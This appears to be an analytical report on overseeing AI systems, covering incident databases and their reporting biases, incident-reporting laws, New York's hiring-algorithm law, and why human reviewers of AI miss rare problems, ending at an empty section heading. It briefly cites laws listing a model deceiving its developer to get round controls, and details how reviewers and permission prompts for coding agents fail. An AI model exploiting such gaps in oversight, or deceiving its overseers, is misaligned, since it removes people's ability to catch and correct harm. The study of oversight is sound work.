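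Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that four named contributors had submitted about half of the 657 incidents listed in the database in May 2024. The most common source was the *Guardian*, followed by *The Verge* and the *New York Times*. The database does not record countries, but a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, listed the United States for 47% of its incidents and India for 2%. India has about four times as many people as the United States, but it may have had fewer AI systems in use.

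The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated stories. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The OECD monitor has six times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but not necessarily six times as many separate harms. Its software may treat articles published more than four days apart as different events, so a death, the family's lawsuit and the settlement could become three entries. The monitor also includes articles about general trends. The AI Incident Database sometimes groups several related events under one title.

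### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass before it appears in a database. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

- **Detection:** someone has to be able to notice the harm, but each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal.
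- **Attribution:** someone has to recognise that the AI system was at fault and not, say, the lender's general policy.
- **Recording:** a record of the harm has to exist and survive.
- **Disclosure:** the record has to reach a person who is willing to report it.
- **Capture:** the database has to pick up the report, which is less likely if it appears only in a local newspaper.
- **Scope:** the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

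A sudden, shocking harm to an English-speaking person who talks to the press has a good chance of passing all six. Serious cases can also be missed when nobody discloses them. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general called OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face one of "80 known incidents". That breach made headlines, but a database that relies on news could easily miss many of the other 79.

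Several filters together can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose a famous chatbot and an obscure credit model each cause 1,000 equally serious harms in a year, and every case passes the recording and scope filters. All figures below are invented.

| Chance that someone or something... | Famous chatbot | Obscure credit model |
|---|---|---|
| detects the harm | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| attributes it to AI | 0.8 | 0.4 |
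| discloses it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| captures it in the database | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Share of harms in the database** | **16%** | **0.4%** |

The chatbot and the credit model cause the same number of harms, but the database would list 160 from the chatbot and four from the credit model. An analyst comparing these counts would conclude that the chatbot was forty times as harmful. A chatbot harm is only twice as likely to pass each of three filters and five times as likely to pass the other, but these ratios multiply to 40 (2 × 2 × 5 × 2).

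An obscure system can also be missing from the database. If the credit model had caused 100 harms instead of 1,000, there would be a 67% chance that none appeared. An analyst who knew the pass rates could correct for them by dividing the four recorded cases by 0.004 to get 1,000. However, nobody knows these rates for real systems.

### Separating harm from exposure

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous, because the number of incidents can rise when more people use the systems. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure separately from harm. They compare two periods and sort the result into one of four categories.

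| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: fewer people face the risk, but it is worse for them |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: safeguards may be working | Receding: may need no further action |

If the data are too poor to establish either trend, the case is unclassifiable. The categories describe the direction of change, not its size, so total harm can keep growing in a "mitigating" case if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls.

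The researchers used the method to ask in how many conversations a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The answers varied enormously depending on the source.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
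| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: harms after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Two entries account for nearly all of the 2025 jump in the AI Incident Database's harm count, and the year's count would be tiny without them. One covered a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms.

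Under-reporting explains only part of the gap between two harms and 2.4 million. Most of the individual cases in the databases involve a death, an injury or a lawsuit, while the estimate counts poor responses, many of which may have led to no injury. But a developer would need to measure poor responses to see whether its safeguards work, and the databases contain almost no information about them.

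To reach the estimate, the researchers started with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied it to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot each week, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. That gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's test results suggested that its default model responded badly in about 60% of them until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% from October.

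On these figures, exposure tripled while the share of conversations with a poor response fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers classify the case as mitigating, with a probability of 59%, compared with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating. They based these probabilities on rough judgements of how uncertain each estimate was.

The totals are probably too high. OpenAI measured poor responses in conversations it described as "challenging", and its model may have done better in ordinary ones. The downward trend is more plausible, but it assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. Companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, may not have, and the estimate contains no separate data for them.

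A broader comparison also suggests that harm per use is falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, combines database entries, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for things such as banned accounts into an index of incidents. Between 2023 and 2025 this index rose almost fourfold while a similar index of AI use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Under-reporting alone could explain the fall only if an incident's chance of being counted had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That would be a very large change in two years, even though journalists may well have lost interest in routine AI failures.

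The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. The only comparison within one company covers OpenAI from 2024 to 2025, when its moderation actions and related reports rose 5.1-fold and its users' messages rose 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by about 12%, but the number of actions depends partly on how hard the company looks. An average dominated by popular chatbots could also improve while a little-used clinical tool got worse.

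### Which findings survive the reporting bias?

A biased collection of incidents can still support fair comparisons if the bias affects both sides about equally. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

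The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and its labels agreed closely with a person's in samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event.

In half of these incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security faults, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In one such case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all incidents.

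The overall figure of one half depends heavily on which incidents reached the databases. Five large companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Its test is lenient, because a general warning about AI errors can count as disclosing a specific failure.

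The contrast between types of harm is more robust because it also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society, and Meta had done so for 61% and 4%. Heavier press coverage of some companies can't explain a difference within one company. Journalists might report system failures mainly when they are serious enough to worry investors, but that effect would have to be very strong to produce such a wide gap.

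Companies now disclose many AI risks to investors more often. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it stayed above 95%. Companies that only deployed an AI system had disclosed the risk in advance in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied one. A missing disclosure gives some reason to ask whether anyone monitors the risk, though a disclosure doesn't prove that anyone does.

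The reporting bias is a bigger problem for findings about which harms are most common. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. Researchers labelled the main harm in each incident and the failure that most directly caused it. Harms to a child's dignity or identity were the largest group (475 incidents), followed by psychological harms (409). Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation together accounted for a third of the incidents.

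Jiao and colleagues caution that their ranking of harms to children shows which ones surface in public reports, not which are most common. Fake nude images that spread through a school leave evidence, and the victims' parents may go to the police, but a child who slowly becomes dependent on a companion chatbot may never appear in a news story.

The researchers also found that 779 incidents stemmed mainly from how people had deployed or governed the AI system, 297 from misuse and only 196 (15%) from a technical failure. This fits the evidence that testing a model alone misses many problems with the finished product. But the 15% may be too low, because a reporter can see that an app is unsuitable for children more easily than they can find a fault in its software. The researchers also agreed only moderately when labelling failures independently, scoring 0.67 on a measure where 1 is perfect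 agreement and firm conclusions usually require at least 0.8.

Individual cases can be useful even when the totals are not. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so checking users' ages or watching for users in distress would not have protected them. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded. Other schools with similar detectors can check whether someone must confirm their alerts first, without knowing how often such mistakes happen.

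### Who has to report incidents?

Laws that require companies to report incidents could uncover harms that never make the news, but the main AI-specific laws apply to few of the systems in use.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk"; providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
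| **To whom** | The EU's AI Office or national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| **When the duty starts** | Already in force for the models; December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems | Already in force | January 1, 2027 |
| **Official summaries** | None required | Anonymised, every year from January 2027 | Every year from January 2028 |

The EU AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, education and lending as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those covered by existing product-safety law to August 2, 2028. The stated aim was to have the necessary standards and support in place first, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

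Stand-alone systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. A private lender's credit-scoring model that went on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, while an identical one released two months later would be covered. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

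The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office will receive these providers' serious-incident reports, which could help it see patterns across popular products, but reports about most other high-risk systems will still go to separate national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine or publish the reports.

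The two US state laws focus on catastrophes and apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most computationally demanding models. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The National Law Review's examples of reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

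California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. New York will allow 72 hours (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York developers must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

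California exempts its AI incident reports from public-records requests, and LAist reports that companies' trade secrets may be removed even from the versions that legislators receive. Outside researchers therefore won't be able to use the reports to check what the news-based databases miss. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, however, and publishing some reports could help attackers.

These laws do not cover many of the deployments that are most likely to go unnoticed. Neither state law would have required FoloToy to report problems with its teddy bear, because the company does not develop frontier models. LAist points out that SB 53 does not cover systems that governments use to score people for benefits or suspected fraud. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports, or even encouraged voluntary ones, as of May 2026. Medical devices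 and automated cars come under separate rules.

Wider reporting duties would help, but only with harms that somebody has recognised. Suppose a law ensured that every known harm from the obscure credit model in the earlier example was entered in the database. The share of harms recorded would rise from 0.4% to 16%. The other 84% would still be missing, because people either hadn't noticed those harms or hadn't connected them with the AI system.

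### What aviation does differently

The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation, but airlines and regulators learn from much more than a list of accidents. In the United States, specialist teams investigate crashes, and the National Transportation Safety Board publishes detailed findings. Commercial flying has become far safer over the decades, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that people in the field attribute much of this progress to such shared records.

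Most AI incidents have no comparable investigation. The AI Incident Database began labelling official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 48 of 962 incidents. Knowing who was responsible didn't make a response more likely. Many incidents drew little or no formal response even when a large technology company had both built and deployed the system.

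After an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian for the first time, regulators published unusually detailed reports. Richards and colleagues describe a study in which Macrae (2022) used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, some of them in the organisation rather than the technology. By contrast, a news article about a chatbot's bad advice rarely contains enough detail for another company to avoid the same mistake.

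Aviation also collects reports of near misses, which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can submit in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people are not reporting their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary, anonymised system for AI, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. A nurse who caught an AI system's dosing error before it reached a patient would then have somewhere to report it, even though the error caused no harm and would not make the news.

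Other advantages of aviation would be harder to copy. Plane crashes are hard to miss, and regulators know roughly how many flights take off, so they can calculate accidents per flight. People denied a loan because of a faulty AI model may never learn of the fault, and few deployers publish how many decisions their AI systems make. Usage figures might be as valuable as more incident reports. If every large chatbot company published its monthly number of conversations about self-harm, researchers would not have to apply one company's 0.15% figure to all the others.

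## Why does attention follow prominence, and when is that justified?

Incident reports bring overseers to problems that somebody else has already noticed. Relying on such reports can be a sensible way to save effort. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) makes the classic argument for this, based on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. It distinguishes "police patrols", in which overseers search for problems, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for complaints.

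### Police patrols and fire alarms

In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of what agencies do, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies or holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to watch agencies and object, such as access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court. Randomly auditing an AI system's conversations is an example of the first kind of oversight, and giving users a "report" button is an example of the second.

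McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms to patrols. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time reviewing decisions that harmed nobody, while complaints direct them to the decisions voters care about. The people who complain also do much of the monitoring. Because laws are often vague, a complaint can help legislators decide what counts as a violation. An agency that expects complaints may also behave better. A legislature that rarely inspects anything may therefore still be exercising oversight.

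Decades of research have not settled whether legislatures control agencies this way, according to *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) reworked the theory in *Learning from Oversight*, and in their version how much legislators learn depends partly on how hard it is to raise an alarm. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, summarise a different criticism from the political scientist Rachel Potter, that agencies respond to the procedures legislators set and can use procedure to their own advantage.

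Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, works only if the people harmed notice the harm, know what caused it and can complain to someone who will act. Users whose accounts Anthropic bans are fairly well placed, because they find out when they lose access, know which company did it and can appeal. Job applicants rejected by an algorithm are much worse placed.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

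Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selected 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women would be 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign in US discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

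For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker might. In autumn 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to half an hour each. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

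The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so a missing audit might mean that an employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so results may differ for warehouses and restaurants.

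The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, has received very few complaints. It had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) counts two in the two years to June 2025. By contrast, DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 829 complaints in 2025 under a law that protects freelance workers, 751 of which alleged unlawful payment practices.

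The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, tested the complaint system by calling the city's helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one operator who advised the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

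| Condition | Freelancer whose client does not pay | Applicant whom an algorithm rejects unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the harm | Yes, because the money does not arrive | Sees the rejection, but not that it was unfair |
| Knows the cause | Usually | Rarely, because employers seldom explain rejections |
| Can complain | Yes | In principle, but most test calls went astray |

The two laws cover different numbers of people, so the complaint totals don't show which one employers break more often. But the totals fit the theory well. Fire-alarm oversight seems to work for unpaid invoices and to fail almost completely for hiring algorithms.

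DCWP had also tried something closer to a patrol, reviewing the published bias audits of 32 companies, and found one problem. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller's auditors described at least 17 potential problems in the same material, involving matters such as the bias auditor's independence and the data used. That figure counts possible violations rather than companies, and nobody has established how many were real. Even so, the gap suggests that DCWP's staff were not equipped for the work. In her *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it. The Comptroller's auditors found that DCWP had also failed to consult the city's own technology office.

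All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published bias audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore leaves out every employer that had not published one, and the most serious violations might be among those employers.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but an agency that waits for complaints is unlikely to find such evidence. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not let DCWP investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it does.

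The city's approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who has led DCWP since early 2026, has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. The agency also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. In May 2026 a council member proposed an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal. A portal would help applicants who already suspect an algorithm was involved in their rejection, but it would not tell the others why an employer rejected them. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) similarly says that violations of this law often come to light only through structured reviews, not individual complaints.

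### Fame and perceived frequency

Besides complaints, another reason attention follows prominence is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 with recorded lists of names. Each list contained 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants who judged which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names.

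In one experiment, the fame of some names was enough to distort people's impression of a list they had just heard. An official who has read dozens of articles about one chatbot could easily make a similar mistake about how much harm it causes compared with a loan-scoring model. News-based incident databases don't correct this, because they contain much the same cases the official remembers. However, recalling names is a different task from deciding where to send inspectors, and an overseer with good figures on usage and error rates would have less need to rely on memory.

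News coverage can be a poor guide to which hiring tools are in ordinary use. Wright and colleagues observe that personality profiles, cognitive tests and software that analyses video attract headlines, while lower-stakes tools appear to be more common. Headlines may still be a reasonable guide to severity, since a tool that infers someone's personality from a video may well deserve a closer look than one that matches CVs to job titles. But readers can learn little from the coverage about how many applicants each tool affects.

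### Incentives to look, and not to look

Even overseers who judge the risks accurately can gain more by examining famous systems. In the US Congress, fire-alarm oversight usually follows a serious failure that makes the news, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016). MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that committees and their chairs can use such oversight to look good to voters and interest groups. A hearing about an obscure scheduling tool would improve their image less, even if it prevented more harm.

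New York's City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI in October 2026, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The city's elected watchdog questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google there (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). It is hard to tell how much publicity influenced that choice. These companies also build the models that many smaller products use, which is a good reason to question them.

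A scandal hurts a famous brand more than an unknown one, so a company has reason to watch its best-known product closely. The law can also give companies reasons not to look at all. Wright and colleagues calculate the maximum fine for ignoring New York's hiring law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published bias audit with a poor result would give the plaintiffs evidence. An employer might reasonably decide that publishing an audit is riskier than ignoring the law.

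The published results are consistent with this. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8. Yet bias auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This doesn't prove that employers hide bad results, because employers with better tools may also be more willing to commission an audit. But anyone who relied on the published audits to decide which tools to investigate would probably get too favourable a picture.

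### What is easy to study

The streetlight effect also favours well-known systems, because they are often the easiest to access. A researcher can test a public chatbot right away for a few dollars. Testing an employer's hiring tool would require the employer's cooperation or a large number of fictitious applications. This may help explain why outside evaluators mostly study popular models, as Reuel and colleagues found, and why DCWP began with companies that others had already listed.

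Starting with accessible cases is reasonable when time is short, but it is a mistake to assume that the remaining cases are similar. Employers that publish a bias audit have at least read the law, so their record is probably a poor guide to employers that have not.

Better records can make obscure cases as easy to inspect as famous ones. Epstein Becker Green's *NYC Employers Are You Ready for a Protected Time Off Law* describes how DCWP, which also enforces the city's sick-leave law, uses payroll records to calculate how often a company's employees take paid sick leave and compares the result with the industry average. Unusually low use suggests that the employer may be breaking the law, even if no employee has complained. A young and healthy workforce might also take little leave, so the agency looks for other evidence.

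The city has no comparable record of which employers use hiring algorithms, and its information about its own AI systems is not very reliable. City & State (2026) reports that a later audit by the Comptroller raised concerns about the city's reliance on agencies to report the AI tools they use.

### The case for watching famous systems most

Concentrating oversight on famous systems can be justified, and the best argument for it starts with their number of users. Suppose a fault causes harm in one conversation in 100,000, and reviewers need 100 hours to find and correct it in any product. Those 100 hours would prevent 100 harms a day in a chatbot with 10 million daily conversations, but only one harm every five days in a product with 20,000.

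Famous systems also attract attackers, because someone who finds a way around a popular chatbot's safeguards can share it with many people. Famous systems also share components with less-known products, many of which run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If one of those models gave the wrong maximum dose for a common painkiller, correcting it could protect the users of thousands of products whose makers had never noticed the error.

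The argument from numbers holds unless the smaller product is much more dangerous per use. In the example above, the smaller product would carry more risk only if its expected harm per conversation were over 500 times as high. That is unlikely for another general chatbot but quite possible for a tool that calculates doses.

The value of further review also depends on how many people are already looking. A famous chatbot has its developer's staff, journalists, academics and millions of users to find its faults. Another reviewer may add little there, while the first person to examine a hospital's dosing tool might find a serious error within a day. A famous system can therefore deserve the most attention overall even if the next hour of review would do more good elsewhere. Extra attention also has to involve real scrutiny. Meta's extra review of well-known accounts mostly delayed the removal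 of their posts.

The argument about attackers is weaker if they can easily go elsewhere. Someone who wants help with fraud has no reason to persist with a well-guarded chatbot if an obscure app offers a similar model with fewer checks. Close monitoring of the famous product may move some misuse to apps that nobody monitors, though it would still stop people who don't know of an alternative.

One correction can protect many deployments only if the fault is in the part they share and the deployers receive the correction. This can fail with hiring tools, for example, because many employers lease the same software but each decides how to use the scores. Wright and colleagues point out that an applicant could meet the same tool at two employers and find a bias audit at only one, because the other gives the score less weight and so the law doesn't apply to it.

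Even if both employers are covered, a bias audit of one may not reveal a problem at the other. City rules allow employers that use the same vendor's tool to pool their data, provided that each contributes its own. In the invented example below, two employers use the same software and have similar applicants, but employer B interviews only those with very high scores.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
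|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A (low cut-off) | 800 of 1,000 | 720 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Employer B (high cut-off) | 200 of 1,000 | 120 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 | 840 of 2,000 | 0.84 |

The pooled ratio is above 0.8, so the tool appears acceptable, and employer A's figures look even better. If A were a famous bank and B a little-known insurer, an inspector who examined only the bank would find nothing wrong. The inspector would need the insurer's own figures to discover that it selects women at only 60% of the rate for men.

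## How well do people review when cases are many and problems are rare?

Sending a reviewer to the right case only helps if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. Psychologists have studied three reasons why people who check long runs of mostly harmless cases miss problems. Vigilance tends to fall the longer someone keeps watch. People also miss a problem more often when such problems are rare, even at the start of a shift. And people who can see a machine's verdict tend to go along with it, which researchers call automation bias. Someone reviewing an AI system could easily be affected by all three at once, but they need different remedies, since a rest break, for example, doesn't make problems more common.

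### Declining vigilance

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep watch effectively. The psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and did only slightly worse after that.

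More varied work may not produce the same decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in England in which two readers examined the screening mammograms of each of more than a million women. For some batches, the two readers worked in different orders, so that they would not both be tired when they reached the same woman's mammograms. Using different orders made no difference to how many cancers they found, and readers did not become less likely to find a cancer as they worked through a batch. But a typical batch covered only about 35 women, so the readers may have stopped before their vigilance fell.

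Reading an AI agent's transcript is probably more like reading mammograms than watching a dial, because each case is different and the reviewer sets the pace. Clicking through hundreds of similar requests is closer to the dial-watching that Mackworth's volunteers did.

### Rare problems

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

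Some of this is a sensible adjustment. If nearly every bag is safe, a screener who is unsure about a bag will usually be right to pass it. Screeners who adjust this way raise fewer false alarms but miss more weapons, which is a bad result when missing a weapon is far worse than checking a safe bag again.

Experienced reviewers also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The effect also occurs with text. In Sawyer and Hancock (2018), volunteers sorting emails were worse at spotting malicious ones when these made up 1% of the total than when they made up 20%.

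Attempts to reduce the effect have had mixed results. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that people had been answering too hastily. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that this helped much less when the pictures were harder to search. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several other methods, and most failed. The exception was interrupting the work with short practice sessions in which targets were common and volunteers got immediate feedback. Volunteers missed fewer rare targets when they returned to the main task.

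Better filtering could therefore make reviewers more accurate as well as save them time. In the earlier example of ten million screened conversations, adding a good second classifier raised the share of flagged conversations that were harmful from about 0.8% (one in 129) to 43%. If people who read transcripts respond to rarity as radiologists do, they would miss a smaller share of the harmful conversations they see after the second filter. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who review AI systems.

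### Automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. Both groups could see the same instruments, which were always correct. Tiredness and rarity don't explain the gap, since both groups did the same task for the same time.

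A wrong AI suggestion can do more harm than no suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

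Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable AI agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. A better monitor may have the same drawback. Reviewers who see the monitor get 99 cases in a row right have less and less reason to check its verdicts, so they may be least careful with the few mistakes that remain.

### Permission requests from coding agents

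Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that Anthropic found users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such frequent approval to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

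By itself, a high approval rate is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, an attentive user who refused only the dangerous requests would approve 99.9%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval could come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work, so it also doesn't show that users trust the agent more.

Anthropic ran a more informative test using commands known to be dangerous, according to a summary by Hyrax, a software site. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed steady.

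The apparent decline in vigilance, from 17% to 5%, accounts for only a small part of the failure. Testers who were still fresh let through 83% of the dangerous commands, so even perfect rest breaks would not have stopped most of them. Rarity may explain some of the rest. People probably also miss dangerous commands because they can't tell from the request what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request had not made the effect clear. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

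Anthropic used its comparison to justify letting the classifier decide. Hightower (2026) reports that this became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier is very probably better at this task. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers may have had less to lose than people working on their own files. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each blocked.

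Users are much more selective about an agent's plans than about its commands, rejecting 39% of plans, according to Hyrax. Plans are fewer and easier to understand, but people may also reject a plan because they wanted something else. More experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they more often turned on automatic approval but also interrupted their agents more.

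### Code review when output doubles

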